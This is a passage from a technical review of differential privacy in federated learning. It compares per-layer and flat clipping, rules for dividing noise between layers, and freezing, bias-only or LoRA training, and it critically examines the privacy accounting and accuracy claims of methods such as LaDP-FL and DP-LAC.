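| 0.010 | – | 25.0% | 23.7% |
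| 0.031 | – | 29.3% | 28.2% |

Per-layer clipping helped only when there was noise, probably because the server's optimiser, LAMB, rescales each layer's step according to the length of that layer's weights. Without noise, this rescaling undoes most of clipping's effect on the relative sizes of the layers' updates. But when there is noise, LAMB rescales it together with the signal, so it can't improve the signal-to-noise ratio of a layer where noise dominates. Updates to the attention layers were about a tenth as long as those to the normalisation layers, so flat clipping left little signal in the attention layers. Per-layer clipping strengthened that signal without adding noise.

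The results for other languages fit this explanation. Per-layer clipping helped less in French and German, where the layers' updates differed less in length.

A better flat threshold probably wouldn't have closed the gap. The average update had length 0.7, so flat clipping greatly shortened most updates, and LAMB then cancelled the overall scale. Without noise, even a threshold of 10⁻⁸ didn't affect accuracy. A different learning rate might have helped flat clipping, since Pelikan and colleagues didn't search extensively for settings.

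None of the noisy runs was private in practice. With a noise multiplier of 0.003, ε was about 120 million. Like McMahan and colleagues, the team assumed that accuracy would stay the same if the number of users grew and the noise on the average update didn't change. With 204,800 users per round from a population of about 70 million, the multiplier would be 0.61 and ε would be 7.2 at δ = 10⁻⁹. That is 200 times as many users per round as in the experiment, but McMahan and colleagues checked the assumption only for a 12.5-fold increase.

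On the same assumption, per-layer clipping would also allow private training with far fewer people. It made fewer errors at a noise multiplier of 0.031 than flat clipping did at 0.003. The higher multiplier would give ε = 6.5 with 51,200 users per round from a population of 1.7 million.

In the image experiments of Bu and colleagues, by contrast, equal per-layer thresholds lowered accuracy. LAMB may account for part of the difference, because it restores reasonable step lengths after clipping changes the proportions between layers.

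### Dividing the noise between layers

Pelikan and colleagues kept the noise uniform. Tan and colleagues also tested different ways of dividing it among layers, using small convolutional networks and 500 simulated clients. The clients' data contained different mixtures of classes. Each round sampled 10% of the clients, and these trained for three passes over their own data. The privacy guarantee applied to whole clients, with ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

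| Thresholds | Noise | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Uniform | 95.20% | 77.89% |
| Equal per layer | Uniform | 93.85% | 76.31% |
| Equal per layer | Size-adjusted | 93.66% | 73.41% |
| Equal per layer | SNR-consistent | 94.86% | 77.16% |
| Medians per layer | Uniform | 94.79% | 78.14% |
| Medians per layer | Size-adjusted | 94.77% | 78.53% |
| Medians per layer | SNR-consistent | 95.42% | 78.95% |

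With equal thresholds, the SNR-consistent rule recovered more than half of the accuracy that per-layer clipping had lost. Its accuracy was still 0.3 points below that of flat clipping on MNIST and 0.7 points below on Fashion-MNIST. Those gaps are small compared with the standard deviations between runs, which were 0.4 to 0.9 points.

The SNR-consistent rule beat flat clipping only when it used median thresholds, by 0.2 points on MNIST and 1.1 on Fashion-MNIST. As in the centralised tests, the non-private medians invalidate the stated guarantee, and their formula gives a lower total sensitivity. The 78.95% result therefore isn't evidence that layer-wise noise does better than flat clipping at ε = 3.

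The choice of thresholds affected accuracy more than the choice of noise rule on Fashion-MNIST. Switching from equal thresholds to medians raised accuracy by 1.8 points under both uniform and SNR-consistent noise, and by 5.1 points under size-adjusted noise. With medians, all three rules were within a point of one another. A private way of setting the thresholds might therefore help more than a better rule for dividing the noise.

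### Other reported gains

Papers on federated methods that divide noise more finely often report larger improvements. *Accuracy-aware differential privacy in federated learning of large transformer models* (Ouyang, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents AccurateDP, which measures how noise in different parts of a transformer affects accuracy and sets the noise accordingly. The abstract reports an average accuracy gain of 7.69% at the same privacy budget, and 9.23% for large models. It doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative gains, and it identifies the competing methods only as the "latest techniques".

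*Privacy-Preserving Rényi Layer-wise Budget Allocation against Gradient Leakage for Federated Learning* (Shi, Gao et al., 2025) reports a gain of about 2% for FedMSBA, a method that divides the privacy budget between layers using Rényi differential privacy and a modified definition of sensitivity. According to the abstract, changing ε or δ hardly affected the method's performance. This is surprising, because a lower ε normally requires more noise. The noise may have been too weak to matter at any setting tested, or the modified sensitivity may have been too low. The abstract doesn't give enough detail to tell.

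Wei and colleagues published the most recent of these results, in August 2026. Their study sets thresholds from private medians, and it also has two problems that limit what it can show about layers. The model had only three parameters and learned the equation y = x₁ + x₂ + 1 from evenly divided data. The main tests also set ε to 0.1 for each layer in each round, and the adaptive method took 2,270 rounds. Simply adding the privacy losses across rounds, as their analysis does within a round, gives a total ε of at least 227.

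The next table sets these methods beside the two controlled comparisons. "Not given" means that the abstract doesn't provide the information.

| Work | Who adds the noise | Privacy unit | How layers' losses combine | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pelikan and colleagues | Clients, in shares equal to central noise | User | One release | Flat clipping |
| Tan and colleagues | Server | Client | Sum of Rényi losses | Flat clipping |
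| Ouyang and colleagues | Clients | Not given | Not given | Not named |
| Shi and colleagues | Not given | Not given | Rényi budgets, rule not given | Not named |
| Wei and colleagues | Clients | Example | Sum of ε | One fixed threshold |

The baseline matters because layer-wise noise can easily beat a poor one. A method might improve on equal per-layer thresholds with uniform noise and still do worse than flat clipping, as the SNR-consistent rule did in the valid comparisons by Tan and colleagues.

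Some layer-wise methods have a different aim, such as protecting sensitive layers more strongly. *FedRE* (2025) gives layers with more sensitive information a smaller privacy budget, and therefore more noise. Its abstract describes its accuracy as competitive with that of existing methods, not better.

### Uneven data and several local steps

Data often differs more between clients than between random batches from one central dataset. This can make per-layer clipping more harmful, because different clients may need to change different layers. Suppose most clients send an update of (1, 1) to a two-layer model, while a few with unusual data send (1, 5). Thresholds of 1 in each layer reduce the unusual updates to (1, 1), so the server can't distinguish them from the rest. Flat clipping with the same total sensitivity gives about (0.28, 1.39), which keeps the ratio between the layers but shrinks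 the update to the first.

Uneven data makes federated training harder even without per-layer clipping. Pelikan and colleagues redistributed their recordings among the speakers at random, which improved accuracy in every non-private setting they tested. The benefit shrank as they used more speakers per round.

In *DP-FedAdamW*, Liu, Xi and colleagues find that uneven data and privacy noise together destabilise AdamW, a variant of Adam, by making its estimates of gradient size more variable. They also find that private training worsens client drift, in which clients' models move apart during local training. According to *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026), fixed clipping and noise can make training oscillate on uneven data. In its method, the server adjusts thresholds using past updates.

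Tan and colleagues argue that uneven data also makes signal-to-noise ratios differ more between layers, which would favour their rule. The rule's gain over uniform noise was 1.0 points in the federated MNIST test and 0.2 in the centralised one. But the two tests also differed in privacy unit, number of local steps and network design. The team didn't repeat the federated test with evenly divided data, so the cause of the larger gain is unclear.

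An update that covers several local steps is usually longer than a single gradient, so it needs a higher clipping threshold. McMahan and colleagues found that a threshold of 15 suited their 20-step updates, while 2 suited updates based on a single gradient. The 20-step updates also tolerated more noise, about 0.01 per parameter instead of 0.002.

Local steps can therefore reduce privacy loss mainly by reducing the number of rounds. The single-gradient method needed many more rounds to reach the same accuracy. With 5,000 users per round and σ = 1, increasing the number of rounds from 3,000 to 20,000 raises ε from 3.8 to 8.9.

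However, more local steps also give clients' models more time to diverge. Pelikan and colleagues cite evidence that deeper layers diverge more, and their convergence bound contains clipping terms that grow with the number of local steps. With more local steps, a single clipping threshold may no longer suit every layer.

### Few clients and noisier updates

With few clients per round, the server has fewer updates to average and less information for setting per-layer thresholds privately. Suppose a model has four layers, σ = 1, and each round uses 50 clients, as in the test by Tan and colleagues. If the noisy counts described earlier may use only 1% of the privacy budget, each count needs noise with a standard deviation of 10. This typically shifts the estimated fraction of clients below a threshold by 0.2. With 5,000 clients, the same noise would shift the estimate by only 0.002.

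Reducing the noise on each count to 2.5 would lower the typical error with 50 clients to 0.05. The counts would then use 16% of the budget, and the noise on the updates would have to rise by about 9%. That extra noise could cancel much of the small benefit from better thresholds. A single flat threshold needs only one count, so adapting it uses less of the budget.

Local noise makes the average even noisier, by a factor of ten with 100 clients, so how the noise is divided between layers might matter more. In the speech experiments, the advantage of per-layer clipping grew from 7 points to about 10 as the noise tripled. But a gain over another method with local noise doesn't show that layer-wise noise would beat flat clipping with central noise.

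Local noise gives clients more freedom in choosing clipping thresholds, because each client can match the noise to its own threshold. *PAC-DP* (2026) uses this freedom to set each client's threshold according to that client's privacy budget. It clips each example's whole gradient, so the thresholds vary between clients and rounds but not between layers.

### Fine-tuning with one threshold

Recent work on federated language models still uses flat clipping. *DP-LAC* (Mehmood, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses LoRA to fine-tune TinyLlama, a language model with about a billion parameters, across 1,000 clients with uneven data. It uses central noise and gives user-level privacy.

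The method sets the starting threshold in the first round. Each client trains locally, tries several thresholds with simulated noise, and chooses the one that changes its loss least. The server counts how many clients chose each threshold, adds noise to the counts, and picks the threshold with the highest result. In later rounds, it lowers the threshold in proportion to any fall in the model's loss on public validation data. If the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.8, for example, a threshold of 8 becomes 7.2. These changes use no privacy budget, because the server calculates them from public data and a model that is already private.

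Mehmood and colleagues report an average gain of 6.6% over the best competing method in each test. This is a relative gain, equal to about 4 percentage points. The table gives accuracy at ε = 4 on SST-2, QNLI and MNLI, which is harder and has three possible answers.

| Method | SST-2 | QNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, tuned | 66.8% | 60.3% | 35.3% |
| Best competing method | 68.8% | 61.3% | 43.2% |
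| DP-LAC | 78.1% | 62.5% | 46.3% |
| No privacy | 92.3% | 83.2% | 76.6% |

The competing methods trained with only a third of the privacy budget because the rest was set aside for tuning their settings. DP-LAC has no such settings, so it trained with the full budget. This comparison is fair if engineers would tune the competing methods on private data, but it doesn't compare the methods at the same noise level.

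In another test, every method had the full budget and started from an untuned threshold of 8. DP-LAC, which shrinks its threshold, reached 84.4% on SST-2 at ε = 4, compared with 63.9% for a fixed threshold. Some of that gain may have come from the fixed threshold being too high. The results also varied considerably between runs. On SST-2 at ε = 2, DP-LAC averaged 67.7%, but the lower end of its confidence interval was 56.5%, below the 57.9% average for a tuned fixed threshold.

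Mehmood and colleagues compared DP-LAC with other ways of setting a single threshold, but not with per-layer clipping. Per-layer clipping may help less with LoRA, because the small trainable matrices have the same shapes in every attention layer. But their updates could still differ in length, as the layers' updates did in the speech model. Running DP-LAC's experiments with both kinds of clipping would test whether the speech result extends to fine-tuning language models.

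## Can some layers be left without noise?

LaDP-FL, the federated method that Li and colleagues published in January 2026, adds noise to some layers and sends the rest as the client trained them. In their tests, it produced much more accurate models than whole-model noise did, but it doesn't satisfy the privacy guarantee they state. A layer can safely go without noise only if private data never changes it or if it never leaves the client.

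### How LaDP-FL works

In each round, a participating client takes five steps:

1. Train the global model on its own data, clipping the gradient to length 20.
2. Measure the length of each layer's weights, and select the layers that reach a threshold R.
3. Compare each selected layer with the same layer of the global model. The client converts both sets of weights into probability distributions and calculates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ. A cap B limits the result, P_k.
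4. Add Gaussian noise to every weight in the selected layer, with standard deviation σ_k = cΔ/(εP_k).
5. Upload the whole model, including the layers without noise.

Here Δ is the limit on how far one example can move the client's weights, and c is a constant from the privacy proof. A smaller divergence means more noise.

The selection rule comes from research on pruning, which removes the parts of a network that contribute little to its predictions. Li and colleagues reason that layers with small weights matter little for accuracy and reveal little to an attacker. But the length of a layer's weights depends on their number as well as their size. A layer of 2.4 million weights of 0.01 has length of about 15, while a layer of 64 weights of 0.5 has length 4. With a threshold of 10, the first layer would receive noise and the second would not.

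LaDP-FL adds less noise to a client's layer the more it differs from the same layer of the global model. The rationale is that if the two layers are very similar, anyone who sees the global model learns more about that client. But each client starts the round from the global model, so the layers that differ most are those the client's data has changed most, and these get the least noise. For small changes, the divergence is about half the variance of the changes to the layer's weights, so doubling every change cuts the noise to a quarter, unless the divergence reaches the cap.

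### Accuracy

Li and colleagues trained two networks over 400 rounds, with 10 of 100 clients taking part in each round. The table compares LaDP-FL with whole-model noise and with AdapLDP, the strongest competing method. Their stated ε is for a single round.

| Network and data | ε | Whole-model noise | AdapLDP | LaDP-FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 58.35% | 73.90% | 77.82% |
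| | 0.5 | 70.59% | 88.39% | 90.06% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.2 | 10.13% | 38.47% | 41.75% |
| | 0.5 | 41.20% | 60.43% | 61.77% |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 10.00% | 35.79% | 38.81% |
| | 0.5 | 63.19% | 76.49% | 75.36% |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-100 | 0.2 | 1.23% | 12.04% | 15.69% |
| | 0.5 | 22.13% | 39.26% | 40.38% |

The abstract reports an average accuracy improvement of 102.99%, which is an average of relative gains over five methods, some of which had learned almost nothing. On CIFAR-100, where guessing gives 1% accuracy, the convolutional network reached 1.23% with whole-model noise at ε = 0.2, so LaDP-FL's 15.69% counts as a gain of 1,176%. Across all 16 tests, LaDP-FL's lead averaged about 22 percentage points over whole-model noise and 2.3 points over AdapLDP. The paper's significance tests use the last five rounds of training as their sample, so they don't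 show how much the results would vary between separate runs.

Li and colleagues also report that LaDP-FL adds 46.14% less noise than the other methods on average, but the amount of noise doesn't explain its accuracy. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.2, the Sensitive DP method added 12% less noise than LaDP-FL and reached only 64.43% accuracy. Perhaps LaDP-FL puts its noise in better places, or the layers without noise do much of the learning.

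These accuracies are surprisingly high for such low values of ε. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* reports accuracies of 47% to 49% at ε = 0.5 for networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with central noise, and a best result of 79.83% at ε = 8. LaDP-FL uses local noise, which should make training harder, yet it reached 90.06% at a stated ε of 0.5. Even whole-model noise reached 70.59%. One reason for the gap is that the ε in the older tests covers a whole training run.

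### The reconstruction test

Li and colleagues also tested whether a curious client could recreate other clients' images. The attacker had no examples of one private class, such as birds, and used the global model to train an image generator for that class. The researchers scored the generated images by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares them as a group with real images of the class. A higher FID means a worse reconstruction.

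| Private class | ε | No noise | Whole-model noise | LaDP-FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.2 | 52.8 | 144.6 | 147.2 |
| | 0.5 | 52.8 | 76.7 | 94.8 |
| Handwritten 5s | 0.2 | 24.4 | 83.1 | 93.8 |
| | 0.5 | 24.4 | 49.1 | 72.5 |

LaDP-FL resisted this attack better than whole-model noise did, but a privacy guarantee has to hold against every attacker. The attacker in this test tried to generate images of typical birds. Its failure doesn't show that it would be hard to tell whether a particular photograph was in the training data, and a different attack could use the layers that have no noise.

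Measured leakage also doesn't reliably indicate ε. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) finds that language models fine-tuned at the same ε but with different training settings leak different amounts, and that the variation is larger with full fine-tuning than with LoRA.

### Gaps in the guarantee

The privacy theorem for LaDP-FL assumes Gaussian noise on all the weights that a client releases, but the layers a client doesn't select have none. Under the accounting condition described earlier, a single layer without noise makes the privacy loss infinite. When only some clients select a layer, their noise partly hides the other clients' weights in the average. But the clients all start from the same model, so they will often select the same layers, and a layer that no client selects has no noise even after averaging.

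The choice of layers and the noise levels also depend on private data. A single training example could push a layer's length past the threshold R or change the layer's divergence from the global model. The theorem assumes that the noise level reveals nothing about that data.

Li and colleagues set δ to 0.02, the reciprocal of the batch size. If 100 clients share CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images equally, each client has 500, and this δ would allow a procedure to expose about ten of those 500 in every round.

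The theorem also covers only one round, and each client takes part in about 40. At ε = 0.2 per round, simple addition gives a total ε of 8 and a total δ of 0.8, which is almost no protection. A Rényi accountant would give a much better total, but only if every layer had noise. To keep the original guarantee over the whole run, the client would have to add more noise in each round. *Taming Noise-Induced Prototype Degradation for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a rule in which the noise grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so 40 rounds would need 6.3 times as much noise per round as a single round does.

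Li and colleagues calculate a cumulative ε, but in a way that favours LaDP-FL. For ResNet-18 at ε = 0.2, they count an ε of 3.6 per round for whole-model noise. This equals 18 × 0.2, which suggests that they add a separate ε for each of the network's 18 layers. If the noise gives the whole model ε = 0.2 in a round, the correct figure is 0.2.

LaDP-FL's total privacy loss is reportedly 63.3% lower, partly because it adds noise to fewer layers. The calculation therefore seems to count a layer without noise as zero, although its actual privacy loss is infinite. Even with this method, the totals are very large. A privacy loss of 3.6 per round adds up to 1,440 over 400 rounds, and reducing that by 63.3% leaves about 530.

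### How much noise the theorem requires

A calculation from the paper's own formulas suggests that the experiments used far less noise than the theorem requires. The learning rate was 0.1, each client trained for two epochs (passes over its data), and the clipping limit was 20. The paper's formula then gives

Δ = 2 × 0.1 × 2 × 20 = 8

This accounts for one gradient step per epoch. With 500 images in batches of 50, a client would take ten steps per epoch, and Δ would be 80.

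At ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.02, the theorem requires c to be at least 1.43B. Since P_k can't exceed B, every weight in a selected layer needs noise with a standard deviation of at least

1.43 × 8 / 0.2 ≈ 57

Averaging ten clients' models reduces the noise to about 18. Weights in a trained ResNet-18 are usually well below 1, and noise of 0.2 was enough to ruin the Reddit language model, so a network with noise of 18 in its large layers could hardly reach 77.82% accuracy.

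The reported amounts of noise don't fit the formula either. For this test, Li and colleagues give the total length of LaDP-FL's noise over 400 rounds as 275,447, or about 690 per round. If each noisy weight has noise of 57, only about 145 of ResNet-18's roughly 11 million weights can have noise. The total might instead be the length of a single vector that joins all 400 rounds, measured after averaging the ten clients' noise, but even then only about 5% of the weights could have the required noise. The experiments almost certainly used settings or formulas that differ from the printed ones, so the 77.82% isn't evidence of what a model can achieve at ε = 0.2, even for one round.

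### Freezing layers at public values

If layers with small weights matter as little as Li and colleagues assume, freezing them would reduce accuracy only slightly. A layer frozen at public values uses none of the privacy budget. However, if private data is used to choose which layers to freeze, the privacy guarantee must account for that choice.

Freezing layers also reduces the total noise, because fewer parameters receive any. *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning* (2025) reports an extreme case with 96 organisations, where the privacy guarantee covers an organisation's whole dataset. A convolutional network with about 500,000 parameters, trained from scratch, did no better than chance. A small final section trained on top of a frozen pretrained network had roughly 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters and reached 85% of the non-private accuracy on images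 and 81% on text. Some of that improvement must come from the pretraining.

How much of a network to freeze depends on the task. In their extended survey, Bao and Bindschaedler tested this with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

| Private data | Whole model trained | Only last layer trained |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech 256 (objects) | 30.55% | 80.74% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 43.53% | 67.90% |
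| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 95.75% | 94.13% |
| ISIC 2018 (skin lesions) | 72.34% | 67.76% |

Training only the last layer helped greatly on the two datasets with hundreds of classes. The models trained for only five epochs, which may have been too few for the whole network to learn so many classes under noise. Training only the last layer did somewhat worse on satellite images and skin lesions, which look less like ImageNet's photographs, so the frozen layers may have suited them less well.

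### Training biases or selected weights

An engineer can also freeze most of the weights within every layer. Bias-only training changes only the final layer and the constants that each layer adds to its outputs. In *SPARTA*, Makni, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared it with other choices on two pretrained vision transformers, DeiT-Tiny and DeiT-Base. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100.

| Trained weights | DeiT-Tiny, ε = 2 | DeiT-Tiny, ε = 8 | DeiT-Base, ε = 2 | DeiT-Base, ε = 8 |
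|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61.2% | 65.9% | 78.2% | 80.1% |
| Last layer | 58.1% | 58.3% | 66.4% | 66.7% |
| Biases and last layer | 69.5% | 69.8% | 78.2% | 78.5% |
| SPARTA's selection | 69.6% | 70.5% | 79.9% | 80.4% |

All the restricted methods also trained the normalisation parameters. For the small model at ε = 2, training only the biases and the last layer raised accuracy by eight points. For the larger model, it made no difference at ε = 2 and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points at ε = 8, where weaker noise made full training more effective. Training the last layer alone was the worst choice for both models, unlike in the Caltech 256 test.

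SPARTA uses the private data to choose which weights to train, and it includes the cost of that choice in the guarantee:

1. Train the biases and last layer privately for ten epochs.
2. Spend one epoch measuring instead of training. For each example, clip the gradient, take the absolute value of every entry, sum over the batch and add noise.
3. Add up these noisy values within each row of a weight matrix, so that much of the noise cancels.
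4. In each layer, keep the rows with the highest totals, up to 20% of the weights, and freeze the rest.
5. Train the chosen weights privately for the remaining epochs.

The measurement uses as much of the privacy budget as one epoch of ordinary private training, so SPARTA trains for one fewer epoch to compensate.

Choosing weights carefully helped only slightly. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, Makni and colleagues got 77.84% accuracy with randomly chosen weights and 78.81% with SPARTA. Choosing from exact gradients, which would break the privacy guarantee, gave 79.26%. Ranking individual weights by ordinary noisy gradients was no better than choosing at random.

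A better optimiser may improve accuracy more than freezing weights does. *DP-MicroAdam* (Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers, 2025) adds noise to every gradient entry, then uses only the largest entries, around 1% of them, for each update. It adds the unused entries to later gradients. The selection uses no extra privacy budget because it comes after the noise, and it can change at every step. On CIFAR-100 at ε = 8, DeiT-Base reached 83.6% accuracy with this method, compared with 80.4% for SPARTA and 78.5% for bias-only training. The last two figures match those of Makni and colleagues, who used a different optimiser, so the gain may not come from the selection.

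### Adding small trainable matrices

LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and adds to it the product BA of two thin trainable matrices, B and A. The product has the same shape as W. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, LoRA of rank 8 trains 16,000 parameters instead of a million. With the same noise per parameter, the noise vector is about one eighth as long.

That doesn't always improve accuracy. In *DP-SelFT*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two language models on four classification tasks. The table gives the average accuracy.

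| Trained part | RoBERTa-large, ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | OPT-350M, ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 73.0% | 74.8% | 75.1% | 59.9% | 65.0% | 67.3% |
| LoRA | 71.3% | 74.9% | 76.0% | 56.2% | 58.4% | 60.0% |
| Attention layers | 73.5% | 74.8% | 74.6% | 58.4% | 63.3% | 65.0% |
| DP-SelFT's selection | 74.5% | 76.1% | 76.4% | 60.3% | 67.3% | 69.2% |

LoRA scored about a point higher than full fine-tuning on RoBERTa-large at ε = 10, but four to seven points lower on OPT-350M. Each task had only 1,024 training examples, so the results may differ with more data.

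DP-SelFT chooses whole layers to train. It first uses ε = 0.3 of the privacy budget to make a private synthetic dataset. It then compares sets of layers using only that data, so it can make any number of comparisons without using more of the budget. For each set, it trains briefly with the most damaging disturbance it can find of the same size as the expected noise, then measures accuracy. It then fine-tunes the best set on the real data with the rest of the budget and keeps the other layers frozen.

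Simulating the disturbance when choosing layers made a large difference. On the MNLI task, with RoBERTa-large at ε = 1, Sha and colleagues got 77.0% with the full method and 76.3% by training every layer. Choosing layers by their accuracy without any disturbance gave only 67.0%, and using ordinary random noise instead barely improved on that. Training a poorly chosen set of layers can therefore give much lower accuracy than training all of them.

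In federated training, LoRA has another problem if clients add noise to both matrices. With noise N_B and N_A, the product becomes

(B + N_B)(A + N_A) = BA + BN_A + N_BA + N_BN_A

The last term grows with the square of the noise level. For matrices of rank r with noise of standard deviation σ on every entry, this term alone is larger than noise of the same level on the full matrix once σ exceeds 1/√r, or about 0.35 for rank 8. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) finds the same pattern in a simulation, where LoRA disturbs the model less than full training when the noise is low and more when it is high.

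FFA-LoRA avoids the last term by freezing A and training only B. According to *Adaptive Selection of LoRA Components in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2026), this limits what the model can learn, so some methods train the two matrices in turn. *Differentially Private Federated Low Rank Adaptation Beyond Fixed-Matrix* (2025) introduces FedASK, which is designed to update both without amplifying the noise. *DP-FedLoRA* (2025) clips and adds noise to each matrix separately, so its guarantee has to account for the combined privacy loss from all the matrices.

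### Keeping layers on the client

A client can also train a layer on its own data and never share that layer. Other people never see it, so it needs no noise. The updates to the shared layers still need clipping and noise because they depend on the client's data.

This approach suits clients with very different data. In *Differential Privacy Personalized Federated Learning Based on Dynamically Sparsified Client Updates* (2025), for example, each client's model has two parts, a feature extractor and a classifier. *Personalized Federated Training of Diffusion Models with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) cites work by Bietti and colleagues in which splitting the model this way can improve the balance between privacy and accuracy. The shared part learns general patterns, and the local part handles details specific to one client. But the paper also describes two methods for image generators that split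 the model this way without a formal guarantee for the shared part.

LDP-FedP3, described in *Strategies for Improving Communication Efficiency in Distributed and Federated Learning* (2025), has each client send only some of its layers and protects them with local differential privacy. A layer kept on the client in one round may still reveal that round's data if sent later, so it needs noise whenever the client sends it.

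Keeping a layer on the client also means that each client must train it on its own examples alone. A client with little data may end up with a poor version, and a new client has none until it trains one.
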